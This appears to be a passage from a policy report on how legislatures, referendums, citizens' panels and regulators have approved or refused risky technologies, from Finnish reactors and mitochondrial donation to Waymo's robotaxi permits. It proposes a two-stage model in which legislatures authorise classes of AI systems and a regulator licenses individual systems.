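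The economic committee defended the change in the Finnish Parliament's *Betänkande EkUB 21/2026 rd* (2026) as a way to make investment less risky and let companies build the same small reactor in several places. It argued that Parliament would still set the conditions for nuclear power through the Act. Oras Tynkkynen, a Green member, replied in the Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026) that decisions with such lasting effects needed democratic backing, and wanted Parliament to keep the vote on large reactors. The 126–61 result is a poor measure of support for ending the vote, because many opponents were objecting to a linked change that removed a ban on nuclear explosives from the Act.

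According to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*, Estonia's parliament amended a nuclear bill during debate to require parliamentary approval for the construction of any nuclear plant, then passed it by 63 votes to 10.

### Justifying radiation in Britain

British ministers must approve each new "class or type of practice" that exposes people to radiation, whether it is a reactor or a machine for scanning lorries. The benefits have to outweigh the health detriment, meaning the years and quality of life that people lose through exposure. The environment secretary makes the decision for reactors, which keeps it separate from the department responsible for energy supply.

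In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for approval of a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. A public consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses, according to the UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*. The government had expected to consult again on its proposed decision, but concluded that the case was too clear to justify the expense. It approved the reactor in March 2026. Both Houses of Parliament also had to agree, and they completed their approval on 13 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026*.

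The approval covers a reactor design, wherever and however often companies build it. Each plant still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning consent. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that only three people spoke when a House of Lords committee debated the regulations, all in favour. One asked how the cost of the electricity would compare with other sources. The minister answered that the assessment had covered economic factors, but that the government considered cost-effectiveness separately. This leaves a gap, because a technology's benefits can outweigh its health risks even when it is a bad way to get those benefits.

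Refusals are rare. The UK government's *Justification Register* (2012) lists one outright refusal, which the pollution inspectorate issued in 1995 for radioactive lightning conductors. Several applicants withdrew. Two large reactor designs received approval in October 2010, after 28 months. Parliament's role is nearly a formality, since the House of Commons last rejected this kind of legislation in 1979, over paraffin prices.

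### Mitochondrial donation

Parliament had a more serious debate about mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment for women who risk passing on certain genetic diseases. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, carry 37 genes that children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can be fatal. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has a tiny amount of DNA from a third person, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

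British law banned the use of such embryos in treatment, but in 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, ran a public dialogue in 2012 with workshops, a survey and open meetings. Participants generally supported the treatment, provided that it was safe enough and closely regulated. An expert panel reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014.

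In February 2015 the Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. MPs could vote according to conscience. The regulations allow two named techniques, and only where a child would face a significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. Parliament left every other use illegal, including infertility treatment, for which some clinics abroad have offered the same technique.

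After the parliamentary vote, the regulator still waited for a fourth scientific review before it licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. It decides on each patient separately. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, and the clinic had reported eight births. The first licence came nine years after the 2008 law, with the vote near the end of that period.

The US Congress stopped the same treatment with much less debate and without a separate vote on it. In December 2015 it put a clause in a spending law that barred the FDA from considering any application to use embryos with heritable genetic changes, and it has renewed the clause since.

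### Norway's test of social benefit

Norway's parliament set the criteria for releasing genetically modified organisms in the Gene Technology Act of 1993 and left the decision on each organism to the government. The government may approve a release only if there is no danger of harm to health or the environment. It must also give considerable weight to whether the release benefits society and promotes sustainable development, and the Act's stated purpose includes ethics. An advisory board on biotechnology, with members from outside government, gives its opinion.

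Under the British radiation test, a large benefit can make up for some harm. In Norway, an organism must first pass the safety test, and it can still be refused because nobody needs it.

Norway has refused several genetically modified products. In 2012 it banned imports of GT73, a weedkiller-resistant oilseed rape that the European Union had approved in 2005, largely because spilled seed could spread. By the early 2020s it had approved no genetically modified crops for cultivation, though it had allowed in a few carnations with altered colours. These carnations offer society little benefit, so their negligible risk seems to have mattered more. The phrase "benefit to society" is also vague enough that two governments could reach opposite decisions about the same plant.

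### A two-stage model for AI

These cases suggest the design described below, in which a legislature authorises a class of AI systems and a regulator then licenses each system in that class. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI.

1. **Define the class.** The regulator describes a group of systems by what they can do and how developers would deploy them. One class might be models that carry out AI research without human direction, used only inside the company. Another might be open-weights models that could help a novice make a biological weapon.
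2. **Prepare the evidence.** The regulator publishes a preliminary estimate of the risks and benefits, who would receive the benefits, and whether a safer class could provide them.
3. **Vote.** The legislature says yes or no by a fixed date. A yes comes with a ceiling on risk and an expiry date. Without a majority in favour, the class stays closed.
4. **License each system.** The regulator can refuse a system in an authorised class, but cannot license one outside it.
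5. **Return to the legislature.** If a licensed system turns out to have abilities beyond its class, the regulator suspends the licence until legislators have voted on the new class.

Developers could not deploy a system from a closed class even internally. This would serve the same purpose as Finland's ban on expensive early steps, because a company that already depends on a system will fight harder to keep it. The original law could authorise ordinary chatbots and similar products in advance, so that only new and more dangerous classes would need a vote. The regulator should be able to issue a blocking order at any time without asking the legislature.

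The limit on risk should apply to all the AI systems in a class combined. British ministers approve a reactor design without fixing the number of reactors. Doing the same with AI could be dangerous, because each additional system can add to the total risk. If legislators accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from a class and the regulator licenses 20 systems, each system can add only about 1 in 200,000 to that yearly chance.

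None of the main bills before Congress would have legislators vote to authorise a class of AI. The closest is the Sanders–Casar proposal, under which Congress itself would ban superintelligence. Some American city councils already vote on surveillance tools their police want to use, but those votes concern a local use, not a general model.

### Speed

The British and Finnish processes were all too slow to be useful for individual AI models, which developers replace quickly. Preparing the evidence took most of the time, and the votes were fairly quick. Finland's Parliament decided on the 2010 reactors eight weeks after the government did, and the British Parliament took six weeks over the Rolls-Royce regulations. An AI regulator could begin preparing the evidence while a model was still in training, and one vote could cover several generations of models.

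Congress is slower than most parliaments, but it can bind itself to a timetable. A 1982 law guaranteed a prompt vote in Congress if a state objected to a nuclear waste site. Nevada objected to the Yucca Mountain site in April 2002. The House voted 306 to 117 in May to override the objection, and the Senate agreed in July. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, while it was still being licensed.

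A guaranteed vote does not guarantee a majority. If legislators were deadlocked, a useful class could stay closed for years.

### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbyists would know the date of a vote on a class of AI and which members were undecided. Finland's 1993 refusal would have become an approval if nine members had switched sides, and eight could have reversed the 2002 approval. AI companies and their investors have the money to try to change that many votes. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Expiry dates would make this worse because the same donors would return every few years.

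Lobbyists also try to influence agencies, where their effect is harder for outsiders to see. A recorded vote at least lets voters know whom to blame, though few choose a candidate because of AI. The two-stage model offers some protection, since a company that wins the vote must still satisfy the regulator. Requiring a larger majority for catastrophic risks would also make the vote harder to sway by lobbying. Opponents can lobby too, and a closed default favours them because they can block approval by winning in just one chamber.

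### What legislators can judge

Under this system, legislators would decide how much risk to accept, for which benefits, and on whose behalf. They would not have to judge technical tests, but they would need to understand the regulator's estimates well enough to notice if the benefits were inflated or the worst case was missing.

The British record is mixed. MPs debated mitochondrial donation for only 90 minutes before the final vote, but they had three scientific reviews and years of public argument behind them. The Rolls-Royce reactor got far less attention. Congress would also need advisers independent of both the companies and the regulator. Its Office of Technology Assessment had a respected group of such advisers, but Congress closed the office in 1995.

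Legislators could examine secret evidence in closed sessions, but they should publish their reasons and the risk ceiling so that the public can tell what they accepted.

### Classes that go out of date

Fennovoima had to return to Finland's Parliament when it chose a different reactor, as World Nuclear News' *Parliament approves Fennovoima's amendment* describes. British fertility law has the same weakness, because a third technique for mitochondrial donation would need new regulations. Finland's new Act avoids this by making the decision in principle more general, but politicians then know less about what they are approving.

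The trade-off is harder for AI because a model, unlike a reactor, can gain abilities after approval. Legislators will have to vote constantly if the classes are narrow, but if they are broad, one vote may authorise systems that nobody had imagined at the time. Developers would also have a reason to keep a model's measured abilities just inside an authorised class, and step 5 works only if testers can detect when a model has moved outside its class.

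If legislators authorise too broad a class of deployments, an expiry date on the authorisation limits the damage. Open-weight models are an exception, because released weights can't be recalled, which makes the authorisation permanent in practice.

This approach works best for a few large steps that legislators can recognise in advance, such as letting AI run AI research without people or publishing the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic. It would do little about a danger that builds up through many small improvements, none of which looks like a new class.

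## Referendums and citizens' panels

The public can also decide directly rather than through legislators. In a referendum, every eligible voter can vote, usually yes or no. On a citizens' panel, a small group of ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before recommending or deciding what to do. Governments find it hard to ignore a referendum, but most voters will have spent little time on the question. Panel members may spend months on it, but they are not elected.

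### Austria's unused reactor

By 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to start it, but public opposition was growing, so he put the question to a referendum. On 5 November, 50.5% voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The plant never produced any power. Parliament banned nuclear power that December and added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

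Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who favoured nuclear power a reason to vote no. The margin was so small that these voters may have decided the result. But Kreisky stayed, and his party increased its majority six months later. The referendum let Austrians refuse the reactor and keep the government, which a general election would not have allowed. They also refused it after the owners had spent the money, when a legislature or an agency might have felt unable to refuse.

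### Swiss and Italian votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Italians can force a vote to repeal a law, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1990 | Allow no new nuclear plants for ten years | 54.5% | The halt ran until 2000 |
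| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% | Existing plants kept running |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Close plants after 45 years | 45.8% | Existing plants kept running |
| Switzerland, 2017 | An energy law that banned new plants | 58.2% | The government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms | 33.3% | The research continued |
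| Switzerland, 2005 | Ban the growing of genetically modified crops for five years | 55.7% | Parliament repeatedly extended the ban |
| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry | 72–81% | Italy closed its reactors by 1990 |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new reactors | 94% | The government dropped its plans, but a later government drafted a new law in 2025 |

Swiss voters repeatedly distinguished between stopping something new and giving up something they already used. They also accepted a five-year halt to genetically modified crops after rejecting a much broader ban. A national research programme then studied the crops and found no particular danger to health or the environment, but parliament kept extending the halt. A temporary refusal gives researchers time to collect evidence, but doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it.

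Both Italian votes came soon after a reactor accident abroad, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The 1987 questions covered matters such as payments to towns that hosted plants, and none asked whether to close one. Politicians inferred from the size of the majority that voters wanted the plants closed.

### California's AI measures

In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) suggest that few if any such votes dealt with nuclear energy. But California held one in 1976, on a proposal to restrict nuclear plants unless two thirds of the legislature found them safe. Voters rejected it by about two to one. The threat of the referendum had already led the legislature to pass milder laws just before the vote, and these still block new plants until there is an approved way to dispose of the waste.

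Campaigners and companies filed at least five AI initiatives for California's November 2026 ballot, but none appeared on it. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) lists 14 propositions, none about AI.

The best-funded effort concerned children's use of chatbots. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, first proposed rival measures. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two measures had merged. The joint measure would have required companies to check users' ages and barred chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children.

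Opponents objected that a company was writing its own rules. LAist reports another criticism, that changing the measure after voters approved it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, a serious drawback for a technology that changes so quickly. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead, according to a statement from the campaign groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026). A month later EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition still pressing the company to withdraw the measure fully. *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Austin, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed laws on children, social media and chatbots in September. It is unclear how much the abandoned measure influenced these laws.

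Another initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have come much closer to public control of deployment. It proposed a commission of seven appointed experts who could "approve, condition, or delay" a major increase in a model's abilities, reach or autonomy. Publishing a model's weights would have counted as such an increase.

The commission would have certified developers whose safeguards matched the best in the industry. A certified developer could proceed 14 days after giving notice. Other developers had to give 45 days' notice and could then proceed unless the commission objected. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether the benefits were proportionate to the remaining harms. It could write rules requiring its approval for high-risk changes, but a missed deadline would have counted as approval.

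The commission could also have delayed an uncertified developer for up to 180 days, but only if a certified rival had shown that better safeguards were feasible. It could not have delayed the whole industry this way, so if every developer had the same dangerous weakness, it would have needed an emergency order. That order would have required substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" and would have expired after 14 days unless a hearing extended it. Voters would have decided only whether to create the commission, with no direct say on any model.

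Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that Oldham filed the initiative in December 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026, three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering. He would have needed 546,651 signatures. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* records that he also dropped a companion measure, which would have required some AI companies to get a commission's approval for their "public benefit plans".

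The average California initiative campaign cost nearly $8.5 million in 2024 (Ballotpedia, 2025), which is a small sum for an AI company but a large one for a private citizen. Supporters of another of the AI initiatives published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people to fund the campaign. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 initiatives submitted since 1911, of which 19% reached the ballot. Voters passed 35% of those, or about 1 in 15 of all initiatives submitted. Proponents can also withdraw an initiative in exchange for a deal with the legislature, so a company that can afford to gather the signatures can use an initiative to bargain even if it never goes to a vote.

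### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings that house AI. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one went against the developers. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

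In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted no when asked whether the council should approve data centres for AI, according to Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Klaus and colleagues note that uncertain voters tend to choose no and keep things as they are. This might explain the Joliet result, but it cannot explain Ohio, where opponents of data centres had to win a yes vote for a ban. The opposition therefore seems real rather than a product of the wording. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before its 21 votes, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

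Two Wisconsin measures set up a kind of prior approval by referendum. One, passed in November, requires voters' consent for any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped GM/JATCO site. Earlier in the year, 66% of voters in Port Washington backed a similar rule for large tax districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

However, voting against a data centre does not by itself stop a company from deploying an AI model. People in Conneaut, one of the Ohio towns that voted for a ban, can still use every chatbot they used before, and they still face whatever danger the most powerful models pose. A company that can choose among 20 towns needs approval from only one. The same data centre might also run a cancer-screening tool one day and a model that can design pathogens the next, and residents voting on the building cannot approve one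 use and refuse the other.

If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and developers might train large models more slowly. That could reduce some risks, but it would delay useful systems and do nothing about models already in use. Trapnell reports that voters were mostly worried about water, electricity and noise. These are good reasons to reject a building, but they make the results poor evidence of what the same people would decide about a particular AI system. The results do show that people will turn down jobs and tax revenue to avoid burdens they consider too great.

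### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 eight residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge recombinant DNA research, a new and poorly understood technology that combines genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting a gene into bacteria. Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at level P3, the second highest of four containment levels defined by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Several scientists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, feared that altered bacteria might escape into the crowded city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, held public hearings.

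In July the city council called for a three-month halt to experiments at levels P3 and P4, and the universities complied. The city manager then appointed a review board, none of whose members worked on recombinant DNA. Its chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the others included a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a philosopher, a doctor and a community activist.

The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months, and the council extended the halt while it worked. Members visited laboratories and questioned scientists for and against the research. They also held a trial-style debate in which each side could challenge the other's evidence. The board concentrated on health and safety in the city and left aside broader questions about where genetic engineering might lead.

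In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 experiments under stricter conditions than the NIH required. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test the bacteria they used and monitor whether altered organisms survived outside the experiment. Each institution's safety committee would need a community representative, and a new city committee would oversee them all. The board also wanted the rules to cover research without federal funding. Such decisions, it wrote, "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

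In February the council turned most of the board's recommendations into law and banned P4 experiments, making Cambridge the first American city to regulate the research. No known outbreak followed, which is consistent with the board having judged the risk well, though most experts had come to the same view. The biotechnology company Biogen still moved to Cambridge in 1982, and many others followed, drawn partly by the city's universities.

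The board had no power to refuse anything. Its work mattered because the council had that power and the experiments were on hold until it decided. The decision applied only within the city. In 1978 a Harvard team that needed a P4 laboratory for its work on the human insulin gene went to Porton Down, a military research site in England.

### A panel on two Korean reactors

South Korea used a much larger panel in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already under construction. The government paused the work and promised to follow the decision of a panel drawn from a random survey of 20,000 people. The 471 people who completed the process studied materials from both sides and then met for three days.

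At the start, about 37% wanted to resume construction and 28% wanted to stop it, with the rest undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to resume. Moon accepted the result although it went against his own policy. The panel also answered a broader question that a yes-or-no vote on the two reactors would not have covered, and 53% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power.

### Panels on AI

AI panels have had much less influence. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early exercise with OpenAI. The non-profit recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, sex, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, it asked them what they most wanted to ensure in efforts to make AI safe. Participants used an online tool to choose between pairs of possible answers, and could also write their own.

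The organisers wanted to know which risks companies should test for, but participants cared more about who would oversee AI and whether anyone understood it. The top-ranked statement was a warning against relying on systems people don't understand, and the bottom-ranked one was a call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild". Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. One said satellite navigation had left people less able to find their own way, and worried that with AI they would also stop thinking for themselves.

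Most of the 1,000 participants never heard an expert or talked to one another, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to the Cambridge board. OpenAI had promised only to join the discussion and to consider and respond to the findings.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans, online | Which AI risks matter most | None |
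| Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | None, though Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | None |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot, over three weekends | How the EU should handle AI | None |

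The Meta exercise was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers the same questions before and after reading balanced materials, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta asked about the product's design but not about whether to release it. Since 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project has consulted people from dozens of countries at a time in its Global Dialogues, but it has no authority over any developer.

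None of these AI exercises delayed a launch. A company could give a panel real power by agreeing in advance not to deploy a model until the panel had reported, or a government could require the company to wait. The panels in Cambridge and South Korea worked under this arrangement.

### Does deliberation improve judgement?

Deliberation can change people's minds. In 2019 Stanford researchers brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less.

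Discussion can also push people apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie ran an experiment in 2005 with groups from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative. Each group came from a single city, so its members mostly agreed already. After talking, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Deliberative polls try to avoid this by mixing people with different views and using trained moderators. A panel recruited only from AI enthusiasts, or only from AI protesters, would probably become more certain of its existing views.

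Participants usually learn more facts, but it is harder to show that their judgement improves, because there is seldom a correct answer to compare it with. A well-informed group can still misjudge a risk. Two British citizens' juries in 2019, each with 18 members who met for five days, offer one encouraging sign. Researchers asked them whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or less accurate but able to explain its decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but put more weight on explanations in hiring and criminal justice. By contrast, people in the survey by Lima and colleagues rated 48 very different AI systems as similarly risky.

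An authority deciding on AI systems needs that ability to tell cases apart, but the jurors were comparing familiar uses whose failures they could easily imagine. No panel has yet had to judge whether the evidence that a frontier model is safe is good enough, and members would probably rely heavily on the experts the organisers chose.

### Objections

Organisers can influence the answer by choosing the question, evidence and participants. The Collective Intelligence Project removed a suggestion that people "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because it considered only statements that someone could act on. A public authority can act on that view by refusing a system, so a panel meant to approve or refuse AI would have to allow it. But organisers do not always get the answer they expect. The project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in its exercise, yet participants wrote all of the top five.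 Organisers would have less influence if supporters and opponents of a deployment each approved the briefing materials and members were chosen by lot.

Small panels also measure public opinion imprecisely. Even with perfect random selection, support for a proposal on a 60-member panel could easily differ by 13 percentage points from support in the whole population. A panel of 471 cuts this to about 4.5 points. A small panel can produce good arguments and conditions, but a narrow vote among its members is weak evidence of what the country would accept.

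Low turnout creates a similar problem for referendums. About 64% of the Austrian electorate voted on Zwentendorf, and less than a third voted to stop the plant. Less than a quarter of the Swiss electorate voted to halt genetically modified crops. Italy's turnout rule is supposed to prevent this, but it lets one side win by staying at home. In 2005, opponents of looser rules on fertility treatment and embryo research urged people not to vote, and turnout of about a quarter made the result void. For AI, a better safeguard might be to keep a dangerous system out of use unless a minimum share of the electorate approves it, since staying at home would then count as refusal.

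A yes-or-no question also leaves out the conditions that might make a risk acceptable. Sweden tried to avoid this in 1980 by offering three options on nuclear power, but all three involved an eventual phase-out and none won a majority. Parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but several are still running. In Cambridge the board could propose conditions and the council could turn them into law. Panels are better suited to working out such conditions. They can also examine secret test results that can't be shown to California's 23 million voters, such as how a model helps to make a virus, if their members agree to keep the results confidential.

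Referendums and citizens' panels can work together. Oregon has used panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters to study some ballot measures and write a page of findings for the official voters' guide. In an experiment on a 2010 measure for longer prison sentences, people who read the panel's page were much less likely to support it. A panel could do the same before a vote on whether to allow a new class of AI. The process would take many months, so it would be practical only for rare, major decisions, not for each new model.

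A vote also cannot protect people from decisions made elsewhere. Seven years after the Zwentendorf referendum, Czechoslovakia started a nuclear plant less than 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. Italy closed its reactors but kept buying French electricity, much of it nuclear. Californians could ban a dangerous AI system in their state and still die in a pandemic that it helped someone in another country start. They would also lose the system's benefits. A state or country therefore has more reason to refuse a system when its refusal would stop the deployment or persuade others to refuse too.

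## Approving a use and approving a general model

California can decide which driverless taxis use its roads, but it cannot stop a foreign company from deploying a dangerous AI system abroad. A driverless taxi does one job, in places that an official can mark on a map. Anyone with the records can compare the number of people it injures per mile with the number for human drivers. A frontier model has no fixed job, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Most of what public bodies have learned about approving and refusing AI comes from systems with a single, limited use.

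### California's two permits

A company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates companies such as Uber, decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers.

The DMV gives permission in three steps: testing with a driver on board, testing without one, and deployment. A California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with the first kind of permit and six with the second. Only three have ever received permission to deploy cars without a human driver.

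The California DMV's latest rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, require a company to test its self-driving cars for 50,000 miles on public roads before deploying them. The company must also describe a safety case that covers the AI software, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. It defines the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car can drive itself, and certifies that the car cannot drive itself outside those conditions. To widen that domain, the company needs a new approval, an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

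Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the business, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car that was just as dangerous would have about an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The test can expose crude faults, but approval has to rest mainly on the safety case, and the best evidence comes only after deployment.

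The DMV considers only safety. When the utilities commission created its permits in 2020, it set wider goals, including less pollution and better transport for disabled people and poorer neighbourhoods. Neither agency has to find that a service's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The vote of August 2023

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials, who had no vote on the request, objected because driverless cars had stopped in traffic, held up buses and got in the way of firefighters. The fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year.

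On 10 August members of the public spoke for more than six hours. Some blind and disabled people wanted the service, while taxi drivers feared for their jobs. The commissioners then approved both applications by three votes to one. John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted yes. He conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she wanted more information about the problems with emergency crews.

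Eight days later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of another Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

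The DMV said Cruise had not shown DMV officials the part of the video that showed the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In *What California regulators want from Waymo*, Nusca (2026) uses the case to show how quickly one incident can derail a business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

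The critics at the hearing had mostly complained about blocked streets, and few could have predicted this accident. The hearing let people argue about who would gain from the taxis and who would have to put up with them. To stop Cruise, the state needed an agency that could demand evidence and suspend a permit without another vote.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, or about 840 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault, and adjusts for the many human crashes that nobody reports to the police.

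The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in all reportable crashes (IIHS) |
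|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

The city figures differ partly because the last column includes minor crashes and covers an earlier period with few miles in Austin. An independent group and Waymo reached almost the same result for injuries overall, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

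Even 271 million miles is too few to establish how often Waymo's cars kill people. At the US average of about one road death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over that distance. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet compare death rates reliably. It also says its crash figures do not settle whether the cars are "safe enough", a question it answers with a safety case before each release.

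Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record.

### The freeway order

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones, the DMV restricted the service. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It also reports a separate incident in San Francisco, in which a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

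On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, under both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV announced the order six days later, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Before freeway rides can resume, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

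The order is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only the surface streets where Waymo's cars are still allowed to operate. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Three cars also made the same mistake at the same closure, which points to a fault in their shared software. Such a fault could endanger road workers wherever the cars meet a similar closure, and Waymo had already tried once to fix the problem.

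Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so data from its older miles partly reflects a different product. He thinks the cars need to be "magnitudes safer" than people for the service to expand. The opposite worry is that regulators will overreact. Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive after the IIHS study that officials should judge the technology on millions of miles of data, not on a single viral video. Nobody has enough freeway data to know whether Waymo is also much safer than people on freeways. If it is, the order will cause some injuries by sending its passengers back to human drivers.

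The DMV did not have to settle that question. It removed one part of the operational design domain and left the rest of the service running, so a mistaken order would cause some delay and inconvenience for passengers, and perhaps a few crashes.

The public had no part in the order but has had more chance to comment on the general rules. The DMV took comments on its draft for 45 days in 2025 and on a revised version for another 15, as FreightWaves reports in *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. The final rules address one of San Francisco's complaints by letting local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

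Expansion now attracts much less debate than it did in 2023. The DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, though CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* notes that service in San Diego still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), its staff approved a passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new type of vehicle.

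### City councils and police surveillance

Some American cities explicitly weigh the benefits of police technology, including AI, against its risks. About two dozen local governments, beginning with Santa Clara County, California, in 2016, have laws on surveillance tools such as licence-plate readers, drones and face-matching software. Most require their elected members to approve a tool before the police use it.

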